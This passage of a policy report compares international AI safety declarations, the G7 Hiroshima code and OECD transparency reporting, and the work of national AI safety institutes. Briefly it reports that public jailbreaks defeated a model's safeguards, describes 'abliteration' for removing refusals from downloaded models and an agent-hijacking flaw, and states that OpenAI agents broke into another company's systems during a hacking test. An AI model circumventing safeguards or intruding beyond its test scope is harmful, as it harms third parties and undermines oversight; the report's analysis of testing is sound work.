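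### A call for mandatory testing

The strongest wording on testing in these texts came from outside the summits. On 21 September 2026, the President of the Republic of Finland published A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, in which national leaders called for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" and for qualified evaluators to have "sufficient access to assess risks".

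The earlier declarations had not covered outside evaluators' access to models, which can determine whether their tests are useful. An evaluator who can only use the public version of a chatbot will mostly learn how often it refuses requests. Only the developer can provide a version that rarely refuses, like those OpenAI uses for its own tests, and enough time to test it.

The leaders' call for mandatory testing is ambiguous. They called for "companies to develop transparent safety protocols" that include, among other things, mandatory testing. Read literally, this means each company should make testing compulsory under its own rules, much as the safety frameworks already do, and a company could accept that without any government passing a law. The separate request to governments covers common standards, shared reports of serious incidents, and access to expertise and evaluation for countries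 in every region, but does not mention a law that requires testing. Stanciuc took the call as a demand for mandatory testing before release, which is surely how the leaders wanted it to be read.

The leaders went further than any earlier group on how to respond to bad results. They asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help to verify compliance, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This is the only one of the eight texts in which crossing a threshold would trigger an international response. That response would be a meeting convened by an institution that does not exist, and states were asked only to explore creating it. Even so, the proposal would involve other governments in what a company discovers about its own model.

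Nobody who could carry out the request about companies had signed it. The statement stayed open for other leaders to endorse, but on 22 September, Stanciuc reported, the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed. France's absence was the headline in Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. No company signed either. The Commission enforces the EU AI Act and so has real power over developers that sell in Europe, but most of the other signatories were asking foreign companies for a favour. (The UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, so staying off the list did not necessarily mean opposing its aims.)

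### Reading the Paris Call closely

Seven weeks later, President Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. This time the companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, though the US government did not sign.

The Paris Call contains two promises about outside testing that are difficult to reconcile. In the first, according to the full text from the Government of the Netherlands, all signatories promise "strict compliance", throughout a model's life, with demanding safety standards that the relevant national authorities have set or "recognized". National authorities are to oversee compliance, and competent outsiders independent of the developer are to evaluate the models.

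The other promise covers only developers. They will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but the same sentence limits this twice, first with "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and then with "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

Suppose a developer works in a country with no official standard for testing frontier models, and its own tests show that a new model is very good at finding unknown flaws in software. The Paris Call's promise of strict compliance does not help, because there is no standard to comply with. The developer must then decide whether an outside evaluation is appropriate and proportionate. The high risk favours one, but the developer makes the assessment itself, using its own results. It may also point to its "existing arrangements" with a government institute, even if these let the institute see a model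 only after release, as happened with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the British institute. If the developer then releases the model, it is difficult to identify any commitment in the Paris Call that it has broken.

Now suppose that the country has a binding standard. The developer must obey it, but it had to do so before it signed.

Because of the word "recognized", the promise of strict compliance might add something in one case, where a government recognises a technical standard without making it law. Companies that had signed the Paris Call would then have promised strict compliance with a standard that no court would enforce. It is unclear which government's recognition would count. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American and the United States did not sign, but if the British or French authorities recognised a standard, the three companies would at least have trouble explaining why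 they ignored it for models they offer in those countries. Recognising a standard is probably the most useful thing a government could do with the text.

The Paris Call is weaker on timing than September's call for pre-deployment testing. It mentions the whole "model lifecycle", as governments did at Bletchley, but never says that testing should come before release. Five of the six countries on the first Paris list had signed the September call only seven weeks earlier.

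The declaration's signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings of our evaluations" in a standard format, so that readers can compare them, and to set up a public repository that could hold testing methods and results. This is a step forward, because no earlier declaration had promised the public any results. The weakness is that the signatories did not say who decides what is sensitive, and the findings that most deserve attention, on weapons or cyberattacks, are also the easiest to withhold.

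Developers only partly addressed what they would do about bad test results. They promised "fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut a model down, including during training and while only their own staff are using it, but did not say when they would use them. The Seoul commitments were less clear about whether they covered such internal use. The promise extends only to operations "within their control", which excludes copies of a model that other people have downloaded. Developers acknowledged a related danger, "abliteration", a technique for altering a downloaded model so that it stops refusing requests, but promised nothing specific about it.

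Other parts of the text are more tentative. Policy makers recognised a need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Signatories saw value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents, but did not decide to create one.

The official versions differ slightly. According to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text, the meeting agreed on the urgency of results in "risk management and verification". The version from the Prime Minister of Canada lacks "and verification". It may have been copied from an earlier draft, but the omission is unfortunate because verification means that outsiders can check whether a company has done what it promised.

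The lists of signatories also differ. The Dutch list of 10 November has three more states than the Canadian list of 9 November, but it omits one company, Sakana AI, and all four civil-society signatories, including Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero. Neither government explained the change. The call remained open to new endorsements, so a count of its supporters is of little use without a date.

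### The objection that the Paris Call lacks teeth

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc, who reported the objection, added that the call sets no shared limits on risk. In *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, Scott (2026) also found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments and whether they could work without the United States and China.

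In *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"), a title that plays on the seven themes of the New Delhi summit, CeSIA argued for an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency writes nuclear safety standards and sends missions to evaluate and inspect. A similar body for AI could set common red lines and check that developers respect them. CeSIA thinks voluntary principles are bound to be abandoned, circumvented or ignored.

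No signatory seems to have answered CeSIA in public. Macron described the meeting much more positively, writing that everyone had made commitments on three priorities, including better "independent and public" evaluation of the most advanced models. This is a generous summary of a promise to support independent evaluation only where appropriate and to publish only what is not sensitive.

The text supports a better defence. The signatories described their aim as laying "necessary foundations" and left the standards to national authorities, so any enforcement would have to come from national law. On that view, it is unfair to criticise a joint statement for lacking penalties that only legislatures can create. This is a decent answer on penalties, but CeSIA's criticism holds on two other points. The defence does not explain why the signatories set no deadline for their common evaluation framework,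 or why they could not write "before release", which would have taken up no legislature's time.

### Who signed as the wording changed

| Text | Countries on the list, with its date | United States | China | UK | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 and the EU, November 2023; New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley testing statement | 10 and the EU, 2 November 2023 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
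| Seoul Declaration | 10 and the EU, 21 May 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 and the EU, 22 May 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris statement | 58, 11 February 2025 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration | 87 and the EU, undated list | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call for Control | 20 and the European Commission, 21 September 2026; 21 countries on 22 September | No | No | No | No |
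| Paris Call | 6 on 9 November 2026; 9 on 10 November | No | No | Yes, on the later list | Yes |

The New Delhi Declaration and the Bletchley Declaration are the only ones of these texts that both the United States and China have signed. The New Delhi Declaration does not address testing. In the Bletchley Declaration, the two countries agreed that developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which is the furthest they have gone together in this series.

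More signatures sometimes went with weaker wording, as at New Delhi and in the two Bletchley texts, but not always. The ten countries at Seoul produced a softer text than the same ten had at Bletchley, and the Paris Call is more hedged than the September call although fewer states back it. The presence of companies may explain the Paris wording better than the number of states does. The September leaders could ask for mandatory testing partly because nobody who would have to submit to it was signing. Developers did sign in November, and the promise about outside evaluation was qualified with "where appropriate". This explanation is a guess, since it rests on one pair of texts and the drafting history is not public.

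The countries behind the stronger language have also changed. In 2023 it came from the ten countries in the Bletchley testing session, including the United States and the UK. Only four of those ten, Australia, Canada, Germany and Singapore, were on the list of 21 September 2026. The leaders of Norway and Finland, which were not represented at Bletchley, were listed first. France, Japan and the UK did not sign in September but had joined the milder Paris Call by 10 November. Canada is the only one of the original ten on both the September and Paris lists. The European Commission signed in September but is on neither version of the Paris list.

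In 2023, the American and British governments supported testing frontier models before release. The demand for such testing now comes mainly from countries that would have to rely on others to carry it out.

### The answers side by side

| Text | Who must test | When | Who sees the results | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Developers, as part of a "particularly strong responsibility" | "Across the AI lifecycle" | Nobody named; countries encourage openness about plans | Nothing |
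| Bletchley testing statement (2023) | Developers, with governments seeing that outsiders test too | Before and after deployment | Governments, including those of countries where the model will be deployed | Nothing agreed; each country may still protect its own citizens |
| Seoul Declaration and annex (2024) | Nobody; leaders "note" the companies' promises | No time given | Governments and their institutes may share information "as appropriate" | Nothing |
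| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | Outsiders, whose evaluations governments promote if a model could pose severe risks | No time given | Nobody named | Nothing; ministers plan to propose shared thresholds |
| Paris statement (2025) | Nobody | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | Nobody; countries recognise "industry-led voluntary measures" | No answer | No answer | No answer |
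| Call for Control (2026) | Companies, and independent evaluators with "sufficient access" | Before deployment | Evaluators; governments share reports of serious incidents | States might meet when a model crosses a threshold, if UN members create an institution |
| Paris Call (2026) | Developers, under any national standards; outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Across the "model lifecycle" | The public, for "non-sensitive findings" | Developers must be able to shut the model down, with no rule on when |

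## The G7 code of conduct and its reporting system

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, G7 leaders announced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, according to the National Law Review's *G7 Leaders Agree on Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct* (2023). The code describes in some detail what developers should do. Since 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has published developers' own accounts of how they do it.

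Japan held the G7's rotating presidency in 2023, and leaders started the Hiroshima Process at their summit in Hiroshima that May, as generative AI was spreading quickly. *G7 Countries Establish Voluntary AI Code of Conduct* (Crouse, 2023) lists the EU alongside the seven governments that produced the code. They could draw on the AI principles the OECD had adopted in 2019 and the promises companies had made at the White House in July 2023. Inflection AI, one of those companies, welcomed the code in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* as a way to make the White House promises operate globally.

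On 1 December G7 ministers endorsed the code along with broader principles for everyone who builds, deploys or uses AI. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call this the first policy package of its kind that G7 leaders had agreed on.

### The eleven actions

The text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists eleven actions, five of which deal with finding and containing the dangers of particular systems.

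Under Action 1, developers should combine their own tests with independent external ones, and should test at several checkpoints, "in particular before deployment and placement on the market". The provision on external testing is firmer than the one companies accepted at Seoul seven months later, which was to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Developers should also test in secure environments, document the testing, and keep datasets and decisions traceable.

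The governments name seven kinds of risk for developers to watch "as appropriate". These include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The list also covers bias, disinformation, and a chain reaction of harm that could affect "an entire city". The list doesn't rank these risks, so a developer can spend its whole testing budget on either bias or pathogens and still say it follows Action 1.

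Under Action 2, developers should monitor a system after release for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, and act on what they find. The governments also encourage them to reward outsiders who report flaws and to keep records of reported incidents. Developers often learn only after release how a model behaves with millions of users, many of whom try things no tester thought of.

Under Action 4, developers should share evaluation reports and information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards with other developers, governments, academics and civil society. However, the code doesn't define an incident, name an office that should receive reports, or set a deadline. Developers who sign the EU code of practice have between 2 and 15 days to report, depending on severity (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025).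 The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* has since proposed a standard format, but it does not oblige anyone to use it. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, May 2026) describes a review of 13 leading model providers, which found that the prevalence of harms and serious incidents was still unknown.

Under Action 6, which covers security, developers should protect model weights, algorithms, servers and datasets, limit access to the weights, run a programme to detect insider threats and review these measures regularly. The protection should be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved". A developer could read that as protection against ordinary criminals or against a foreign intelligence service, which costs far more.

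Under Action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for "all new significant releases". It should include details of safety evaluations, important limitations, risks to society, and the results of red-teaming used to help decide whether the system was ready to leave development. Companies at Seoul promised to report much less. But the G7 governments set no deadline for publication either, so a report published three weeks after release, as Google's was for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguably still complies.

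The other six actions are broader. Developers should adopt and disclose risk management policies (Action 5), label AI-generated content where they can (7), and invest in safety research (8). They should also prioritize systems that address problems in areas such as climate change, health and education (9), contribute to technical standards (10), and take care over data quality, privacy and copyright (11). Action 9 has little to do with dangerous models, but every company can report something favorable under it.

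### What the code leaves out

The code contains no numerical thresholds, whether for computing power, capability or expected damage. It also does not define "the most advanced" systems, so each developer has to decide whether the code applies to it.

The G7 code comes closest to a duty to stop in its preamble, which says organisations "should not develop or deploy" systems in ways that facilitate terrorism or "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", among other harms. This wording is broader than the stopping rule companies accepted at Seoul, because it covers any substantial risk and not only those beyond a company's own threshold. But it is weaker in practice, because nobody has to define "substantial" and no test result triggers the prohibition. Seoul signatories have to state their thresholds in advance, so outsiders can at least ask whether a model has crossed them.

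The code has no sanctions, and each jurisdiction may apply its actions in its own way. This flexibility was probably necessary for eight parties with different laws to reach agreement in five months. However, the governments also committed to proposing "monitoring tools and mechanisms to help organizations stay accountable", which led to the reporting system.

### How a developer reports

In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, G7 ministers asked the OECD for a way to monitor use of the code. The OECD drafted a questionnaire and tested it between July and September on 20 organisations from ten countries, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process reporting*. Academics and civil society contributed to the questionnaire, but so did organisations that would later answer it. The OECD's *G7 reporting framework* describes the drafting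 as "informed by leading AI developers". The reporting system opened on 7 February 2025.

1. The organisation checks that it is eligible. It must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI.
2. Staff answer 39 questions in seven sections, on risk evaluation, security, transparency, governance, content labelling, safety research and benefits to society. The OECD estimates in OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* that this takes three to four hours. (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.)
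3. The organisation attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge.
4. The OECD's staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work.
5. The OECD publishes the report in full and lists the organisation, with its logo, on a web page for participants.
6. The organisation reports again within 12 months.

The first version, OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, consists mostly of open-ended questions. Organisations describe how they test a system's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage", whether they use outside experts, and how they protect unreleased model weights. No question in this version directly addresses thresholds for dangerous capabilities or when a company would withhold a model.

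Nobody checks whether the answers are true. Under the OECD's rules, its staff "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", and a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. A company could describe a red-teaming programme it had never run and still pass every check at step 4, as long as its links worked.

The OECD has two powers that might matter. It can request supporting information, which it will not publish, and it can remove an organisation from the list if the organisation gave inaccurate information or acted out of line with its report. Removal is the only penalty in the system, but nobody has the job of looking for such cases, so a removal would probably depend on a journalist or a whistleblower.

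### The first 25 reports

The OECD's launch announcement (2025) named 13 companies that had pledged to report, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All 13 submitted reports within the year. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists the 19 reports published in the first batch, and its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gives a total of 25 for the first round.

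*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest outside study of the system. It is based on the 24 reports available by late November 2025, 110 survey responses, and interviews with people who had designed or used the system. Nine of the 24 reporting organisations were Japanese and seven were American. None was from Britain, France or Italy, although those countries' governments had helped to write the code.

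Frontier developers were a small minority of the organisations that submitted reports. Of the 20 companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, only five appear in the table of reports that Bogen and colleagues compiled: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta, xAI, Mistral AI and all Chinese developers are missing. Inflection AI is also missing, despite its supportive statements in 2023. The other reports came from telecoms companies, software firms, consultancies and one South Korean secondary school, Fayston Preparatory School, whose report ran to 14 pages, compared with ten for Anthropic's.

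The OECD published its own analysis in September 2025. *How are AI developers managing risks?* covers 20 of the reports, and a summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, lists ten findings, several of which are relevant to dangerous models.

- Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology firms paid more attention to risks to society as a whole and had more advanced ways of evaluating them.
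- Many organisations used red-teaming and AI tools to test other AI systems, and secure test environments were common.
- Companies that sell to consumers usually published reports on their models, while those that sell to businesses mostly put the information in contracts.
- Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few beyond the largest had working watermarks or similar tools.
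- Working with governments and academics was common, and working with civil society less so.

Participants also said that filling in the form had helped them internally, because technical, legal and executive staff had to agree on who was responsible for what. The benefit is modest, but the claim is believable because participants had little to gain by making it up.

In its more enthusiastic announcement of the analysis, the OECD (2025) said that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The evidence can't support that claim, because the analysts had only one round of reports, written by the companies themselves, and a single round can't show improvement over time. The analysis establishes only which practices 20 willing organisations wanted the public to know about.

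Bogen and colleagues were more critical, finding most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out, and they rarely included figures such as error rates. The reports were also hard to compare because thirteen described company-wide practice, ten combined this with accounts of particular models, and one concentrated on a single model. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, likewise partly attributed the wide variation to the unstructured form.

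The least expected finding by Bogen and colleagues concerns the companies with most to tell. Firms under heavy public scrutiny, with plenty of staff to write a detailed answer, sometimes gave less detail than smaller ones and sent readers to documents they had already published. (Google, Microsoft and Amazon all give money to Brookings, which published the study, and one of its authors has since joined Amazon's cloud business, so the study is not obviously biased against large developers.)

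### One answer beside the code

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is among the more informative reports from a frontier developer. Readers can compare its account of testing with Action 1 of the code point by point.

| What developers should do under Action 1 | What OpenAI reported | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Use independent external testing | More than 100 outside red-teamers tested GPT-4o; OpenAI also worked with the US and UK institutes, METR and Apollo Research | OpenAI's system cards (its safety reports) describe some of this work, and the testers can confirm or deny it |
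| Test "in particular before deployment" | Red-teamers had versions of GPT-4o for several months before release | OpenAI's own account, unless a tester speaks publicly |
| Test in secure environments | OpenAI runs "certain types of testing" in them | Nothing |
| Use test results to reduce risk | Findings "often lead to" new instructions, retraining or added safeguards | Very little, since OpenAI gives no case in which a result delayed or stopped a launch |

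On paper, OpenAI's report matches the code well. It describes internal and external testing before release, gives figures and names partners, and the documents it links to exist.

OpenAI's answer leaves gaps. Its detailed example is GPT-4o, which was then eleven months old, and OpenAI doesn't commit to the same effort for its next model. The company reports outside findings "where possible and relevant", and it decides when that applies. A reader can't tell how much access the testers had, or whether they raised a concern that OpenAI overruled.

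OpenAI's entry on secure environments matches the code only partially at best. Under the code, all testing "should take place in secure environments", while OpenAI said it did this for certain types of testing. No official was responsible for asking about the rest. The gap looks more serious than it did in 2025, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a hacking test in 2026.

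Public reporting is easier to check because anyone can see whether a report exists. Under Action 3, developers should publish a report for all significant new releases. OpenAI wrote that it "typically" does so for significant releases that "advance the frontier of capabilities" or bring new kinds of risk. This policy is narrower than the code's and could exempt GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released the same month without a safety report.

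Most of the answers in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) direct readers to the company's Transparency Hub, a website that it maintains. The whole answer on testing, for example, is one sentence pointing to a section of that site. The information may well be there, and copying it into a form would have been tedious. But a report is meant to record what a company said on a certain date, and Anthropic can change its website at any time. Its safety framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, up from version 2.1 when the company reported in April 2025. Someone who follows the links now may not find what Anthropic was vouching for then.

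### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched a new version of the system in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a trial with organisations from seven countries. In its announcement, the OECD (2026) emphasised wider participation, "with a particular focus on small and medium enterprises". The first form had suited such firms badly. Bogen and colleagues found that niche application providers and advisory firms often know little about their upstream suppliers and have few staff to spare, which can make it hard for them to answer questions about data quality or risk mitigation.

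The new form, OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, is easier to fill in but still long. It has 31 numbered questions instead of 39, or more than 70 counting the lettered parts. Respondents now state whether they develop models, build applications or simply use AI systems, and each question is marked with the roles it applies to. Many open questions are now checklists followed by space for an explanation.

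Although the form was redesigned for small firms, its new questions are more searching for frontier developers. Question 1A is about how an organisation defines the thresholds at which severe risks become unreasonable "unless adequately mitigated". That phrase comes from the Seoul commitments, which a footnote names, so a government-backed form now covers the main promise that companies made there. Organisations without formal thresholds may describe their other policies instead. Under question 2, respondents state whether any national AI safety institute takes part in their testing. They must also explain who decides to deploy a model, on what evidence, and which safeguards must be in place first.

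Other additions cover AI agents, including whether people can interrupt an agent mid-task. Respondents can also report on the two New Delhi commitments, which cover usage data and testing in different languages.

Tick-boxes make answers comparable, which addresses the main complaint about the first round, but they can also hide large differences in practice. Two developers can each tick "independent third-party red teaming" when one gave outside experts three months with an unrestricted model and the other gave them a weekend with the public version. Developers could describe such differences in the space for explanation, if they choose to use it.

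More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new form by the time of the announcement. They included Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. Mistral AI and Cohere, which signed at Seoul but are missing from the first-round reports, also pledged. Many of the others were French start-ups, and some were users of AI, such as RATP, the Paris transport operator, and Zalando, an online fashion retailer. Wider participation helps businesses that want to know how their suppliers handle data, but it does almost nothing to reduce the risk of someone using a model to build a weapon, because organisations like RATP have no model capable of that to report on.

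Bogen and colleagues had suggested a separate, lighter form for organisations that struggled with the main one, to avoid lowering expectations of everyone else. The OECD kept one form for all. That could still work, even with small firms included, if the OECD uses the role labels to analyse model developers separately in its next review, which will draw on reports submitted by 1 September 2026. If it summarises everyone together, as it largely did in 2025, the handful of answers about catastrophic risk will be hard to find among dozens about privacy notices and staff training.

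The OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the trial of version 2.0 repeat the earlier sentence saying that the OECD does not verify the substance of the answers.

### The case for the code, and the case against

Supporters can point first to the common format. Before 2025, someone who wanted to compare how Google, NTT and OpenAI handle security had to search each company's website for documents organised in different ways. Now one site publishes their answers to the same question. Enterprise customers can use these answers when choosing a supplier, and critics can quote the dated public statements later.

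The code also has unusual reach. Companies in eight countries reported in the first round, including nine Japanese organisations that had not signed at Seoul. Government support is wider, with 57 countries and one region in the Friends Group that backs the process. However, Bogen and colleagues counted 13 Friends Group countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, whose organisations cannot report because of the OECD's eligibility rule. Two companies based in the Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, signed the Seoul commitments but cannot report under the G7 code, even though their government supports the process.

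The other attraction is that a report takes only a few hours, which is a small burden even for a start-up. A demanding audit would have attracted far fewer volunteers. But requiring so little work also limits what a report can prove, because a careless company can write the same reassuring paragraphs as a careful one just as quickly. Readers can therefore infer little about how careful a company is from the fact that it has reported.

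The main objection to the system is that participation is voluntary and companies describe their own practices. A developer with poor practices can write vaguely or not report at all, and it faces few consequences either way. The 25 reports therefore can't show how the industry behaves, and they are least informative about the developers a regulator would most want to hear from.

According to the OECD, participants objected strongly to ranking the reports, arguing that it would punish honesty and deter companies. The objection has some merit, since a company that admits to a failed safeguard would score worse than one that keeps quiet. But Bogen and colleagues point out that good practice improves a company's reputation only if outsiders can tell it from bad practice. If nobody ranks or verifies the reports, an honest company earns no more credit than a vague one and has less reason to be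 honest the next year.

Self-selection would be fairly easy to reduce. Governments buy a lot of software, and they could favour suppliers that submit a serious report, as Bogen and colleagues suggest. Self-description is harder to deal with, because even a better questionnaire can't establish that a test took place or was any good. Checking that requires someone outside the company to have access to the model.

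## What national AI safety institutes do

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced models and develops better ways to test them. Britain opened the first in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten other countries. Governments wanted their own testers because a promise to test a model means little if only the company that made the promise can run the test.

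Suppose a company reports that its new model gives no useful help with a nerve agent. The company's own staff chose the questions, graded the answers and decided how hard to try to draw out the model's best performance (called "elicitation"), all with a launch date to meet. Government scientists don't have that deadline, and some can consult classified material on weapons that company staff may not see, but they don't have the model themselves.

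### The British, American and European bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It grew out of a taskforce that the government gave £100 million in 2023, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. Bloomberg calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). The latest Budget put another £500 million into AI security, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), but that money also has to pay for cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

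AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it relies on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. Developers have still cooperated enough for it to find dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. Other national institutes and independent evaluators also use Inspect, its free testing software.

The US AI Safety Institute, created under President Biden, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits an order President Trump signed in September, which made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

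The centre's budget is small. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

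CAISSI belongs to the Commerce Department, but the White House has been drawing it closer. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there and answer to the president's science policy director and the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. A month later, an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), describes the centre as a "tiny" division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

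The move has some justification, because test results are more useful when they reach people who can act on them. But outsiders have little reason to trust a testing body that publishes nothing and answers to an administration committed to American leadership in the technology it tests.

The European AI Office is part of the European Commission and is both a regulator and a testing body. Under the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer for documents. If the documents are not enough to determine whether the developer has complied, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself and demand access, including to source code. These powers, which are backed by fines, took effect in August 2026. The Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, though their work ranged from research funding to regulation. It buys much of its technical expertise from outside,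 and that year it offered contracts worth about €9 million for help assessing risks from the most capable models.

The other institutes mostly do research and give advice. Japan put its institute inside an existing government technology agency in 2024 and uses it to draw up guidance with several ministries. Singapore's is at Nanyang Technological University. France's institute, INESIA, links government laboratories and the national cybersecurity agency without creating a new agency. None of the three can order a company to submit a model before release.

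| | UK: AISI | US: CAISSI | EU: AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Science and technology ministry | Commerce Department, with growing White House control | European Commission |
| Power to demand a model | None | None of its own, though other parts of government can restrict a release | Yes, for models on the EU market |
| Money | £100 million for its predecessor in 2023; an unstated share of £500 million in 2026 | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 | About €9 million in contracts for outside technical help, offered in 2025 |
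| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | "Tiny", with no permanent leader in November 2026 | More than 125 in 2025, most of them not testers |
| Access before release | By agreement with companies; interrupted in September 2026 | By agreement, and through a voluntary federal framework | No general right to test before release |

### One test, from agreement to release

In autumn 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model is long out of date, but the institutes published more about this test than is usual, and it shows what each side contributes.

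1. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. It had already agreed in April to work with its British counterpart.
2. Anthropic gave both institutes access to the new model before its launch.
3. The institutes ran separate but complementary tests of the model's knowledge of biology, its skill at hacking, its skill at software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards.
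4. Under the agreements, the institutes could give the company feedback on possible safety improvements.
5. Anthropic decided to release the model, and did so on 22 October. Neither institute had a veto.
6. On 19 November, four weeks after the launch, the institutes published a summary of their findings.

To test hacking ability, the American testers used 40 public challenges in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude solved 32.5% of them and the best other model they tested solved 35%, a difference of one challenge. The British testers used 47 challenges, including 32 they had written privately so that no model could have seen the answers in training. On the apprentice-level challenges, Claude solved 36%, against 29% for the best other model. A reader of only the American results would have thought the new model slightly behind its best rival, although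 it was ahead in the British ones.

The findings on safeguards were more worrying. The American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering what it should refuse, and most of them worked. They tested only the model's built-in safeguards, so the result does not show how well any extra filters would have worked. The model was on sale despite these findings. This did not break the agreement, which set no standard that a model had to meet.

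In December 2024 the same two institutes published a test of OpenAI's o1, which solved 45% of the American set of hacking challenges. The institutes used the same set for both models, so the two scores can be compared.

Tests like these can change a product even when the tester cannot veto its release. In 2025 the American centre found two previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could, in about half of attempts, take over the computer systems it was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Companies usually welcome such findings because repairing a flaw costs less than suffering an attack. But voluntary access has not yet been shown to work when the finding is that a model is too dangerous to sell.

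Institutes can test open-weight models without the developer's permission, but only after release, when anyone else can download them too. In 2026, Britain's AISI compared the hacking skills of open-weight and closed models. It found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The shrinking gap limits what testing a closed model can achieve. If an institute persuades a company to hold back a dangerous hacking skill, defenders gain perhaps half a year before a similar skill is freely available.

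Release decisions in the United States have since moved partly from companies to the government, though not to the testers. In June 2026 Anthropic needed permission to release its Mythos 5 model, and The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reported that more than 100 companies and institutions would get it. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISSI has a role in the voluntary testing framework that the White House finalised in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot tell how much CAISSI's results count.

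### Ten members trying to get the same answer

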